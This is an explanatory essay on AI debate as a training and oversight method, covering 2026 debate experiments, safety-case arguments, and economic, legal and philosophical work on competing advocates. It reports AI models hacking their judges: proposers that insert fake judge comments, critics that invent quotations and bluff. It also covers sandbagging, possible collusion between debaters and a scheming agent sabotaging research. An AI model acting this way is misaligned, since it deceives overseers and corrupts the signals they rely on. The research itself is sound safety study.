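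Refutation seems to have contributed little to judges' accuracy. Across all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time after reading debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. The experiment also assigned one debater the wrong answer and relied on hidden information, so it left open whether training would work without these conditions.

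### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported training runs with neither feature. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout and could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

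Each debate had three steps.

1. The model, as proposer, writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, as critic, reads the solution and responds in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times, and the proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour.

If the proposer wins six of the eight verdicts, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1. Both sides can reason privately before they write.

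For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic. They trained another using a program that checked its final answers against the correct ones, to estimate how much the model could learn from perfect grading. In the other runs, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

### What the model learned without a critic

When the proposer faced the judge alone, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or as a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. It also skipped steps, adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

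Kenton and colleagues tracked this judge hacking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge's verdicts are all correct and about 0 if they are no better than chance. Suppose the proposer solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge approves 63 of the right solutions and 6 of the wrong ones. It therefore rejects 7 right solutions and 24 wrong ones, and the coefficient is:

(63 × 24 − 6 × 7) / √(69 × 70 × 30 × 31) ≈ 0.69

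The numbers under the root are the totals of approved, right, wrong and rejected solutions. Now suppose the proposer learns to make wrong solutions look convincing, and the judge approves 24 of the 30 wrong solutions. Approvals rise from 69 to 87, although the proposer solves no more problems, and the coefficient falls to 0.14. In the real runs without a critic, the reward also rose while the coefficient fell.

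With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the other tricks.

### How much of the gap debate closed

The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems that were not used for training.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
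|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Training with correct answers raised the peak from 72.6% with the judge alone to 77.3%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. Adding a critic raised it to 74.7%, a gain of 2.1 points. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that debate recovered 45% of the gap (2.1 / 4.7).

In absolute terms, that is about two more problems solved per hundred. The percentage is also imprecise because it divides one small difference by another. If the single run with correct answers had peaked at 75.9%, the lower end of the range Kenton and colleagues give for it, the same two points would have been about 65% of the gap. They calculate a probability above 99% that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

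They rightly consider the stability more important than the peak. To stop training at the peak, a developer has to know when accuracy starts to fall, which requires correct answers, and debate is meant for tasks where nobody has them. In the runs without a critic, a developer who saw only the judge's rewards would have seen steady progress and kept training while the model got worse, whereas stopping late did little harm with debate.

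Some of this stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer, which could have delayed judge hacking as well as progress in mathematics. However, when they matched proposers and critics from different stages of training against each other, both roles seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through, and accuracy held up after that. They also saw no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

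### A weaker judge and instructions to mislead

Kenton and colleagues then made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool it sooner. A critique helped, and letting the proposer reply to the critique helped more. With both, accuracy was almost as high as with the normal judge and a single critique.

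Rebuttals had made little difference with prompted debaters, and they didn't help the normal judge in these runs either. They may be useful mainly when the judge can't work through the problem on its own. But the debaters didn't use the extra turn to narrow their disagreement, which is its purpose in theory. The critic invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the proposer responded with accusations and text in capital letters.

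In another test, the prompt told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, though sometimes clumsily, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training on the judge's verdicts overrode the instruction, and accuracy peaked at about the same level as before. This worked with and without a critic, though the judge was more robust with one. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild, since a model that had acquired a dishonest goal during earlier training might be harder to correct than one prompted to give wrong answers.

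### Critics that learn to bluff

The good results depended on the word limits. In preliminary runs without them, accuracy collapsed because the judge favoured length and the critic won almost every debate by writing longer and longer attacks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training with current models unless developers restrain the players.

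Even with limits, the critic used bold type and capitals, and insisted that the judge must reject the solution because of a catastrophic flaw. It also pointed out real gaps, and quibbled over matters such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In most runs, its prompt told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but it received no reward when the judge approved a solution, and by the end it rarely conceded. A prompt that asked only for the strongest case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

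Kenton and colleagues argue in their post that this matters less than it seems. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The proposer's answer has to survive the harshest attack, and the developer then discards everything the critic wrote. The critic also speaks second, so it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. But they admit that the bluster "does not necessarily inspire confidence", and that word limits may prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

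Wells, Velja and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2026, which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work. They trained an open-weight Qwen model on easier mathematics problems. With a weak judge, the proposer was more accurate than one trained without a critic, but less accurate than one trained on correct answers. However, the critic learned to harshly condemn every solution, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version, the critic first said the solution appeared correct, then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

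The proposer could improve despite these worse verdicts because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge approves 20% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones, a right solution still gets twice as much reward on average. But the difference could keep shrinking until the proposer can no longer learn from the verdicts.

Kenton and colleagues think the two studies differ partly because the Qwen model had nearly mastered its problems before training began. They believe this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. That may explain some of the difference, but Kenton and colleagues' own critic also bluffed, and it dominated the game when it could write at length. Carro and colleagues call preventing such exploitation "an open challenge".

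The model also keeps what it learned by writing the critic's speeches, even if those speeches are discarded. In Kenton and colleagues' runs, the same model played both proposer and critic, with different prompts, so the model that would later answer users had also practised bluffing. They leave the question of how debate training affects deception outside the game to future work.

A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests why honest criticism is hard to learn. They kept the proposer fixed and rewarded the critic based on the correct answers. The critic learned to label solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. Debate needs a critic with this second skill, which was much harder to learn in this test. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too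 erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

### Whether the critic has to learn

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute in 2026. It generated many solutions to each problem and many critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with the judge. Like training, this selection favours whatever the judge rewards, but it doesn't change the models.

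For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A weaker open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew ten of its solutions at random, allowing repeats, and kept the one with the highest score. It would choose the best of the 50 with probability 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a single random draw. They could do the same calculation for a critic that kept the critique most damaging to the proposer.

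The main experiments covered 28 questions involving programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but reduced its accuracy. Adding a critique prevented the drop in accuracy. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs, where letting the proposer reason for longer worked better than debate.

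Selecting the most effective critiques instead of using ordinary ones made essentially no difference to the proposer's accuracy. If that held in real training, developers could get the benefit of criticism without training a critic to win, and avoid much of the bluffing. It would also weaken the case for debate as a contest, which assumes that trying to win makes an opponent better at exposing errors.

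By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics did no better than having no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. Wu (2026), in *RLAC*, also found that critics trained with the model improved factual text and code more than fixed ones did.

The disagreement may come from how strongly each method optimizes the proposer's solutions. A fixed critic has fixed blind spots, and a proposer needs many rounds of training to find and exploit them. Choosing the best of ten solutions may be too little optimization to exploit them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this possibility, and its confidence intervals are too wide to rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

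The substitute also can't show a trick spreading from one problem to others. Kenton and colleagues found signs that judge hacking spreads easily. When the model was rewarded for correct answers, it did much better on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller when the reward came from a judge. They suggest that a way of fooling the judge works on almost any question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

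### What a safety case would need

Even if debate training kept the judge accurate, a developer would still have to show that the resulting system was safe to use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched how a developer might do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example is an agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The argument has four claims.

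1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies.
2. With those strategies, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share does not grow once the company starts using the system.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

A good reward signal mainly supports the second claim. That claim also requires human judgements without large systematic errors and a protocol that can deal with obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind as the protocol.

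The first claim fails if exploration hacking keeps a model from trying strategies that would earn more reward. One proposed test is to train the critic further while the proposer stays fixed. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. Kenton and colleagues compared debaters from different stages of training and found that learning had slowed, but this does not show that the debaters had found their best strategies. Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained small models that initially underperformed on purpose. In separate experiments, weaker judges and longer debates each slowed the models' recovery.

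Both debaters must also try to win. Kenton and colleagues note that two misaligned models could instead work together to fool the judge. They therefore start with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and hope that training will keep them that way.

To support the third claim, the company would continue debate training while it used the system. It would run a debate on every answer and action, and regularly update the model using the results. This is meant to stop a model that behaves well in training from behaving differently afterwards. But some mistakes would take effect before the next update, so the method suits only settings where a few mistakes are tolerable.

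The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it would take to cause serious harm. Suppose sabotaging a research paper takes 20 bad actions and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run. An error rate of 0.1% would then allow about one bad action per run. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, because a scheming model might save its errors for the moments that matter most. If the agent could continue its sabotage from one run to the next, 20 runs might be enough, so the company has to reset the data centre.

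This argument doesn't work where a single error could be disastrous. UK AISI says that the case isn't strong with current techniques and that a major gap is how to rule out exploration hacking. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that correct, honest answers may not be enough either, because a model could debate honestly and still have other hidden aims. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 debate proposal, expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

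### Use in released models

No laboratory is known to have used debate to train a released model. Kenton and colleagues describe their runs as research and plan to extend them to tasks whose answers a program cannot check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* mentions that debate "has been used in training pipelines", which may refer only to research runs like these.

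## What economics and courtroom experiments say about competing advocates

Economists and legal scholars studied contests between advocates long before anyone proposed AI debate. Juries, buyers and politicians often have to rely on better-informed people who have a stake in the outcome. Whether the decision-maker learns the truth depends heavily on whether the advocates can lie and how well the decision-maker understands their motives.

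### Sellers who stay silent

Suppose a used car has an inspection score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The seller can show the buyer the inspector's certificate or stay silent, but can't forge it. The buyer will pay $1,000 per point of the score he expects.

If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect a 3 and pay $3,000. A seller with a 4 or 5 therefore does better by showing the certificate. Once they do, silence means a score of 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer offers only $2,000. Now the seller with a 3 shows the certificate too. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, worth $1,500 on average, so the seller with a 2 also shows it. Only a seller with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the certificate, so the buyer can infer that a silent seller has a 1.

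*Verifiability and effective persuasion* (2023) calls this the unravelling argument. It works only if everyone knows that the seller has the information and that nobody can fake it. The buyer in the example learns everything from a single self-interested seller. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the parties want.

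A naive buyer thinks a silent seller has an average car, so he pays $3,000 for cars with a score of 1 or 2, which is $1,500 too much on average. Suppose a rival dealer has a copy of the certificate and wants the buyer to think badly of the car. The rival shows it when the score is 1 or 2, and the seller shows it when the score is 4 or 5. If neither shows it, the score is 3, as the buyer assumes. He therefore always pays the right price without thinking about anyone's motives. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can replace sophistication in this way if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

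Competition alone is not generally enough to lead a naive or poorly informed decision-maker to the truth. In a footnote to *Strategic behavior at trial*, Botelho (2001) describes a seller in Milgrom and Roberts' model who truthfully reports that a product meets one standard but doesn't mention a stricter one that it fails. A buyer who has never heard of the stricter standard has no reason to be suspicious, and a second seller won't have a reason to mention that standard if their own product also fails it.

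People are often less suspicious than the theory requires. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) reviews two experiments in which senders could stay silent but not lie. In the first, with one sender, some information stayed hidden. In the second, competition between senders significantly increased disclosure but did not make it complete.

A zero-sum debate gives the two sides opposed interests by design. This is a good argument for making debaters compete before a naive judge, such as the one in Kovařík and Carey's model, but it relies on the debaters having evidence that nobody can forge.

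### When competitors hide more than partners would

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can either increase or reduce the information revealed. In their example, two companies each sell a drug that works well for one patient in five. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can hide its results or publish them, and publishing lets each patient find out whether that company's drug would work well for them. The table gives the shares of all patients who buy from companies A and B, in that order.

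| | B hides | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A hides | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| A publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Publishing attracts cautious patients. But if only A publishes, four patients in five learn that its drug won't work well for them, and those who always buy something switch to B. Each company sells more by hiding its results, whatever the other does, so both hide them and half of the patients buy nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their joint sales, both would publish and 68% of patients would buy.

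The problem disappears if each company can also publish results about the other's drug, because each would gladly do so. Gentzkow and Kamenica's general condition is that any one party can reveal as much as all of them could together. When this condition holds, competition never leaves the decision-maker with less information than collusion would, whatever the parties want. Otherwise, competition reveals less than collusion for at least some preferences.

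Two copies of one model with access to the same documents nearly meet this condition, but a debate in which each side could discuss only its own answer would not.

### Persuaders with exactly opposite aims

The results are stronger for zero-sum contests. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2022) examined persuaders who commission studies whose results everyone sees. In one example, a politician has to vote on a climate bill while lobbyists on both sides commission reports.

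Suppose the politician thinks there is a 60% chance that the bill is needed, and votes for it whenever that chance is above 50%. Without more information, the bill will pass. If a study revealed the truth to the politician, the bill would pass with a probability of only 60%, so the lobby that opposes the bill gains by commissioning one. If the politician had started at 40%, the bill would have failed without new information, and its supporters would have commissioned the study instead.

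Either side can always choose to reveal everything, so neither will accept less than it would get if the truth came out, and because the game is zero-sum, neither can get more. Ravindran and Cui show that if the studies leave the politician in doubt, one side can nearly always do better by changing its study. So for most zero-sum preferences, every equilibrium reveals the truth completely. When there are only two possible truths, this happens whenever the persuaders care at all about which information comes out. Gentzkow and Kamenica had proved a very similar result for persuaders who can make their studies depend on each other's results, and Ravindran and Cui show that independent studies are enough.

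Their result can fail when each side has only a few kinds of study to choose from. In related models they describe, each persuader can reveal facts only about itself, and some information stays hidden.

These theorems don't prove that debate works, because they leave out the main difficulties of scalable oversight. In the models, nobody can fake a result, and the decision-maker understands every study perfectly. Gentzkow and Kamenica say they assume that no party can drown out information with useless messages. The proof for zero-sum games also requires each side to be able to reveal the whole truth, which an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can't do.

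### When lying is possible but costly

Debaters can usually write whatever they like, although a lie may leave them worse off if it is hard to construct or if the judge finds out. In *Competition in Costly Talk*, Vaccari (2021) models two experts who both know the truth and want opposite decisions. Each reports a number to a decision-maker, who should say yes if the true number is positive and no if it is negative. An honest report carries no penalty, and the penalty for a lie grows with its distance from the truth.

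The decision-maker would learn nothing from the experts' reports if lying had no downside for them, and would always learn the truth if lying were impossible. When lying is possible but has a downside, Vaccari finds equilibria in which the decision-maker still always learns the truth. But these depend on implausible beliefs. When the decision-maker receives an unexpected report, she has to assume that an expert has deliberately acted against his own interests.

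Under more sensible beliefs, there is essentially one equilibrium. In it, each expert sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, so the decision-maker can't always infer the facts from the reports. If the experts are evenly matched, she follows the more extreme report. If one reports +40 and the other −30, for example, she says yes, which is a mistake if the true number is −5 and the first expert told a large lie.

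Albertazzi and colleagues tested a game like this in the laboratory. Participants played 30 rounds in groups of three. In each round, two experts saw a number between −100 and 100, and a decision-maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One expert always wanted the guess to be positive, and the other always negative. In one condition only the first expert sent a report, and in the other both did.

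Hearing from both experts did not improve decisions. Each expert spent about as much on lying as a lone expert did, so total spending roughly doubled, but each persuaded the decision-maker less often. In both conditions, decision-makers did better than they would have in an equilibrium that revealed nothing, but worse than in the most informative one. In some earlier experiments that Albertazzi and colleagues review, a second expert helped, but in others it made no difference. In one market experiment, competition led sellers to lie more often and made buyers more credulous.

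The wasted spending is a serious problem for courts, but less so for AI debate, where an extra argument takes only some computing time. The failure to improve decisions matters more. However, the experts in this experiment could only state a number. They couldn't show evidence, answer each other or point out an inconsistency, so the experiment tested competing assertions rather than debate. It also fixed the cost of lying in advance, whereas in a debate the main risk of lying is that the opponent may expose it. The result is a warning about questions on which neither debater can show the judge anything to check.

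### Trials as ways of estimating

Trials follow two main traditions. In the adversarial procedure typical of English-speaking countries, the parties gather and present the evidence, and the judge or jury mostly listens. In the inquisitorial procedure typical of continental Europe, a neutral official gathers and presents the evidence.

Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, describes how continental and adversarial trials differ when a witness testifies. A continental judge reads the case file beforehand, asks the witness to tell the story freely, and then asks questions. The parties can add their own questions afterwards. The judge may form a theory while reading the file and pay more attention to testimony that fits it. An adversarial judge or jury can keep an open mind for longer. But lawyers prepare their witnesses, whose memories may shift towards what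 the lawyer hopes to hear, and a skilful cross-examination can make reliable testimony look doubtful. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025) argues that people who take a side in a legal contest, such as lawyers, come to interpret the evidence in its favour.

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare the two procedures as methods of statistical estimation. Their inquisitorial court averages a sample of evidence, while their adversarial court uses only the most favourable piece of evidence that each party can find. The parties know more about the case, but the inquisitor is neutral. Kobayashi and Froeb find that neither procedure is always better.

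To see why, suppose a court has to estimate a loss that is really $50,000, and that ten honest estimates exist. An inquisitorial court averages all ten. In an adversarial trial, the claimant presents the highest estimate, the defendant presents the lowest, and the court averages the two. The table shows the standard error, or typical error, of each method.

| How the estimates are spread | Average of all ten | Midpoint of highest and lowest |
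|---|---|---|
| Evenly between $40,000 and $60,000 | $1,830 | $1,230 |
| In a bell curve with the same standard deviation | $1,830 | $2,490 |

When the estimates can only fall within a fixed range, the two most extreme ones show roughly where that range ends, and the middle estimates add little. When they follow a bell curve, the extremes are flukes, and a court that relies on them loses the best evidence, which is in the middle. The parties could make up for this by gathering more estimates, but they would need roughly 70 in total to match the accuracy of the inquisitor's average of ten.

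### Biased and unreliable courts

In an earlier 1996 model, which Botelho describes, the same two economists asked whether competition could correct a naive and biased jury. They compared evidence to coin flips. The jury has to estimate how often a coin lands heads. The claimant shows the jury heads, the defendant shows it tails, and each side pays for every flip it makes. The jury wrongly treats the flips it sees as a random sample.

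Suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time. The claimant needs an average of 1.25 flips to get a head, and the defendant needs an average of 5 to get a tail. Because each tail takes four times as many flips, the defendant produces only a quarter as many. The jury sees four heads for every tail and correctly concludes that the coin lands heads 80% of the time. An initial prejudice doesn't change this if it works like a few imaginary flips that the jury has already seen, because the favoured side gathers less evidence and the other side gathers more.

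Farmer and Pecorino later showed that competition doesn't correct every kind of bias. For example, if the jury gives each head twice the weight it deserves, four heads for every tail count as eight, and the jury concludes that the coin lands heads 89% of the time instead of 80%. An honest debater with enough evidence can overcome an AI judge's mistaken first impression, but a judge that overrates a certain style of argument will keep overrating it however much evidence it sees.

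The coin model also shows that the truth can have an advantage because evidence for it is easier to find. A language model can write a confident paragraph just as easily for either side, so a model arguing for the truth would have this advantage only when it has to produce something the judge can check.

In *Adversarial Decision-Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) assume that everyone has the same evidence and that the parties disagree only about what it means. This is close to a debate with a capability gap between the debaters and the judge. If the court can always tell which of two interpretations fits the evidence better, both parties offer the best one, because the opponent could beat any other with a better one. The court can therefore get the best interpretation from two biased parties even if it couldn't construct that interpretation itself.

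If the court sometimes gets the comparison wrong, exaggeration pays. Let L₁ and L₂ measure how well the two readings fit the evidence. The probability that the court chooses the first is:

L₁^λ / (L₁^λ + L₂^λ)

The number λ measures how reliable the court is. When λ is zero, the court chooses between the two readings at random, and as λ increases, the court picks the better reading more often. Suppose the best reading of the evidence implies damages of $50,000, and the defendant proposes that amount. The claimant proposes $80,000, using a reading that fits the evidence only a quarter as well. If λ is 1, the claimant wins 20% of the time, and the average award is $56,000. If λ is 2, the claimant wins about 6% of the time, and the average award is about $51,800.

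Froeb and colleagues find that when both sides exaggerate, awards tend to favour the side with the less likely and more extreme reading. The bias disappears as the court becomes more reliable or the amount of evidence grows.

This particular motive is weaker in the usual form of AI debate. A claimant who wins with an extreme reading gets more money, but a debater earns the same reward for any win, so it gains nothing from an extreme claim unless the claim is persuasive. Developers would restore the motive if they rewarded debaters in proportion to how much they changed the judge's view.

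### The courtroom experiments

In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested whether adversarial presentation helps people resist their own prejudices. College students decided whether a man who had responded with force to an assault in a tavern had acted in lawful self-defence. The case consisted of 50 short factual statements, half suggesting that the force was justified and half that it was not. The researchers led half of the students to expect a guilty defendant.

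In the adversarial version, one person read the 25 statements against the defendant and another read the 25 in his favour. In the other version, one person read all 50, still grouped by side. The format made no significant difference among students without the planted expectation. The biased students found the defendant guilty significantly more often when a single person read everything. The difference was largest partway through, after the students had heard only the facts against him.

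Both groups heard the same statements, so the experiment cleanly tests the effect of hearing two voices instead of one. Damaska accepts its findings but objects that it did not measure accuracy. No independent standard established whether the defendant had acted lawfully, so the students who resisted their bias may have been the ones who got the case wrong. The students also had no reason to doubt the statements, which made the exercise more like hearing closing arguments than evidence. The single reader was also a poor imitation of an inquisitorial trial, in which the judge questions witnesses.

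In 2000, Michael Block and colleagues published an experiment that did measure accuracy. One party deserved to win, and the other, who deserved to lose, knew a damaging fact. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the evidence, and a referee listened passively and then decided. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry, and the parties were only witnesses. A party caught lying or embellishing earned nothing.

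Which procedure worked better depended on what the deserving party knew. When the damaging fact was entirely private to the opponent, the inquisitorial referee uncovered it more often and reached more accurate decisions. Adversarial procedure did better when the deserving party had a clue to what the opponent was hiding, probably because a party with a clue knows what to ask about and has more reason than a neutral referee to keep asking.

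Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, found that adversarial referees were more inclined to divide the money equally when the fact never came out. In later work on the same data, they found that inquisitorial referees were more accurate in such cases. An AI judge that has to name a winner can't divide the money, but it might give both answers a probability near 50%. That provides little to learn from, though it is safer than a confident mistake.

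### Which condition two copies of a model resemble

Two copies of one model are much closer to the condition in which the deserving party has a clue, because they have had the same training and usually read the same documents, so each can work out what the other is likely to leave out. Michael and colleagues also suggest using the same model on both sides to remove the differences in skill and information that critics of adversarial trials complain about. In American criminal cases, for example, the prosecution usually has more money and better access to the police and forensic laboratories. Lawyers on either side may also keep evidence secret until the trial to surprise the other side.

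On this evidence, debate between copies should be good at exposing facts that a dishonest debater wants to hide. But if only one copy runs a search or a test, the two no longer have the same information, because the other doesn't know what it found. Developers can fix this by letting each debater see the results of the other's searches and tests.

Identical debaters also lack the independent information that human opponents have. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) proved that adversarial procedure is strictly better than inquisitorial procedure even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. But as Gentzkow and Kamenica explain, Shin's two parties each have an independent piece of information, while a lone investigator has only one. Two copies of a model tend to have the same knowledge and the same gaps, so competition between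 them can bring out information the model has but can't add what both copies lack.

Block and colleagues' experiment also concerned a fact that anyone could understand once it was revealed, so it doesn't show which procedure is better when a debater has to explain a difficult step of reasoning to a weaker judge.

### A neutral investigator

If inquisitorial trials sometimes work better, developers could replace the two debaters with one neutral AI that gathers evidence for both sides. Michael and colleagues reply that such a system would need a direct incentive to seek the truth, and that creating this incentive is the problem debate is meant to solve.

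This is a strong reply where nobody can check the answers. A legal system can appoint a magistrate with no stake in the case, but a developer can't easily tell whether a model is neutral. Rewarding the model for reports that seem neutral to people would repeat RLHF's existing problem with human approval. The economic comparison doesn't help either, because Kobayashi and Froeb assume that an idealised inquisitorial system is neutral but don't explain how to achieve that neutrality.

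Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise a model by Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) that gives another reason to prefer advocates. An employer needs someone to gather information that takes effort to find, but can't see how hard anyone works and can base pay only on the final decision. The employer does better to hire two advocates with opposite interests than one unbiased investigator. An investigator who finds strong evidence on both sides may leave the decision unchanged and so go unrewarded, while an advocate who finds strong evidence for one side changes the decision and earns the reward. Training debaters on the judge's verdicts creates similar incentives. The comparison is imperfect, though, because developers can see much more of a model's work than its effect on the verdict, including its searches and often its written reasoning.

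Debate also depends on a neutral party, the judge, so Michael and colleagues' reply doesn't show that debate avoids the problem of neutrality. If the judge is an AI, somebody has to train it to favour the better argument. Comparing two arguments should be easier than conducting a whole investigation, so debate reduces the problem without removing it. Michael and colleagues themselves call it an open question whether weighing two hostile versions of the facts leads to the truth.

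A model may also be neutral enough to be useful without any guarantee that it will always be neutral. The better critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, which were free to agree with a solution, are an example. Developers can test such a critic on questions with known answers, but they can't rule out that it behaves well on those questions and misleads them on others. An opponent would be most valuable in that case.

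Courts can combine competing advocates with inquiry by the judge. Botelho notes that American federal judges may appoint their own experts in addition to the parties' experts, and continental judges let the parties question witnesses. An AI judge could similarly hear two debaters and run its own searches and tests, or consult a different model. This would help most with evidence that both copies of the debating model had overlooked.

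## The philosophical case against adversarial argument

Economists and legal scholars ask when competing advocates help an outsider decide. Some philosophers object more fundamentally to testing a claim by trying to defeat it. They have human arguers in mind, so part of their case doesn't apply to AI models, but the rest applies equally to AI debate.

### Why opponents are useful

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that people need opponents whether they are right or wrong. Nobody is infallible, so we can trust an opinion only if others have been free to attack it and have failed to refute it. An opponent gives us the chance to correct a false opinion. Even if our opinion is true, we have to answer objections to understand why, or else we hold it as a prejudice. Aikin and Vollbrecht, in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), quote his summary of this point: "He who knows only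 his own side of the case knows little of that". Mill thought that most often each side has part of the truth and supplies what the other is missing.

Mill did not expect opponents to persuade each other. He admitted that open discussion often makes committed partisans more extreme, but thought it benefited calmer listeners who hear both sides. AI debate likewise doesn't require the debaters to agree, as long as the judge learns something.

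However, Mill wanted those listeners to hear each opinion from people who believe it and defend it in earnest, rather than rely on a teacher's summary of the other side. In most debate experiments, researchers assign one model an answer to defend, which may differ from the one it would otherwise give. Mill would probably have accepted such a debater as second best, since he also said that when an important truth has no real opponents, we should imagine some and give them the strongest case a skilful devil's advocate could make.

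Sincere opponents are useful partly because they try hard, and a reward for winning can make insincere debaters try hard too. But sincerity also filters opinions, since one that somebody holds has already convinced at least one person. An assigned falsehood may have no support except the debater's ability to make it sound good.

### The adversary method

*A Paradigm of Philosophy* (Moulton, 2003; first published in 1983) describes how philosophers came to test all their work through opposition. They defend general claims, and their colleagues look for counterexamples. They reason that a claim is more likely to be correct if it survives the most extreme opposition, and that any gentler test would favour the claim. Moulton objects to treating this method as a paradigm, the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's word for a framework that settles which questions and methods a field takes seriously.

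1. Philosophers judge a claim by whether its defender can answer an opponent's objections, above all counterexamples.
2. An opponent has to attack claims one at a time and accept many of the defender's other ideas for the sake of argument, but most claims belong to a larger system of ideas.
3. People rarely abandon a system because one of its arguments fails. They need a better system to replace it.
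4. A counterexample can defeat an argument, but it gives no positive reason for another conclusion and doesn't show how a conclusion fits with other ideas.
5. Philosophers who write for opponents choose questions on which somebody disagrees, and neglect work that explains or builds.
6. Surviving opposition is therefore a poor measure of much good reasoning, and philosophers should not use it as the only measure.

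Moulton concludes that she might have little against the adversarial method if it were one among many, except that hostility rarely brings out people's best reasoning.

Her main example is an argument about abortion that she admires. Judith Jarvis Thomson grants her opponents that a fetus is a person, then asks the reader to imagine waking up connected to a talented violinist who will die unless he can use the reader's body for nine months. If the reader may disconnect him, abortion isn't necessarily wrong just because a fetus is a person. This is an effective reply to people who think it is, but it leaves out most of what a woman making the decision has to think about, such as how the pregnancy came about, what she owes to other people and what kind of life the child would have. An analogy that included all of this would just be another case of abortion.

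Moulton finds the same neglect in work on free will, where she says philosophers have produced many arguments that it exists but no positive account of what it would be. She also notices that vague claims do well under this method. An author can give a few examples, promise a full theory later and dismiss every counterexample as a detail to settle then. An AI debater could use the same trick, and cross-examination is a direct remedy for it.

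The fourth premise is weakest for yes-or-no questions. A number is either prime or not, so refuting one answer establishes the other. It is much stronger when nobody has listed all the possibilities. If we find a fatal flaw in one transport plan for a city, we still know very little about which plan to adopt.

As an alternative, Moulton suggests asking which plausible premises would make an argument a good one, why the argument matters and how it fits with other beliefs. These questions suit Descartes better than a model that may be deceptive, because a reader who supplies the best missing premises helps make a misleading argument convincing. She also suggests that some disagreements come from differences in experience that no argument can remove. Her example is religious belief. A less controversial example is the trained intuition that experts in the physics debates could not show to a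 judge.

### Winning and losing

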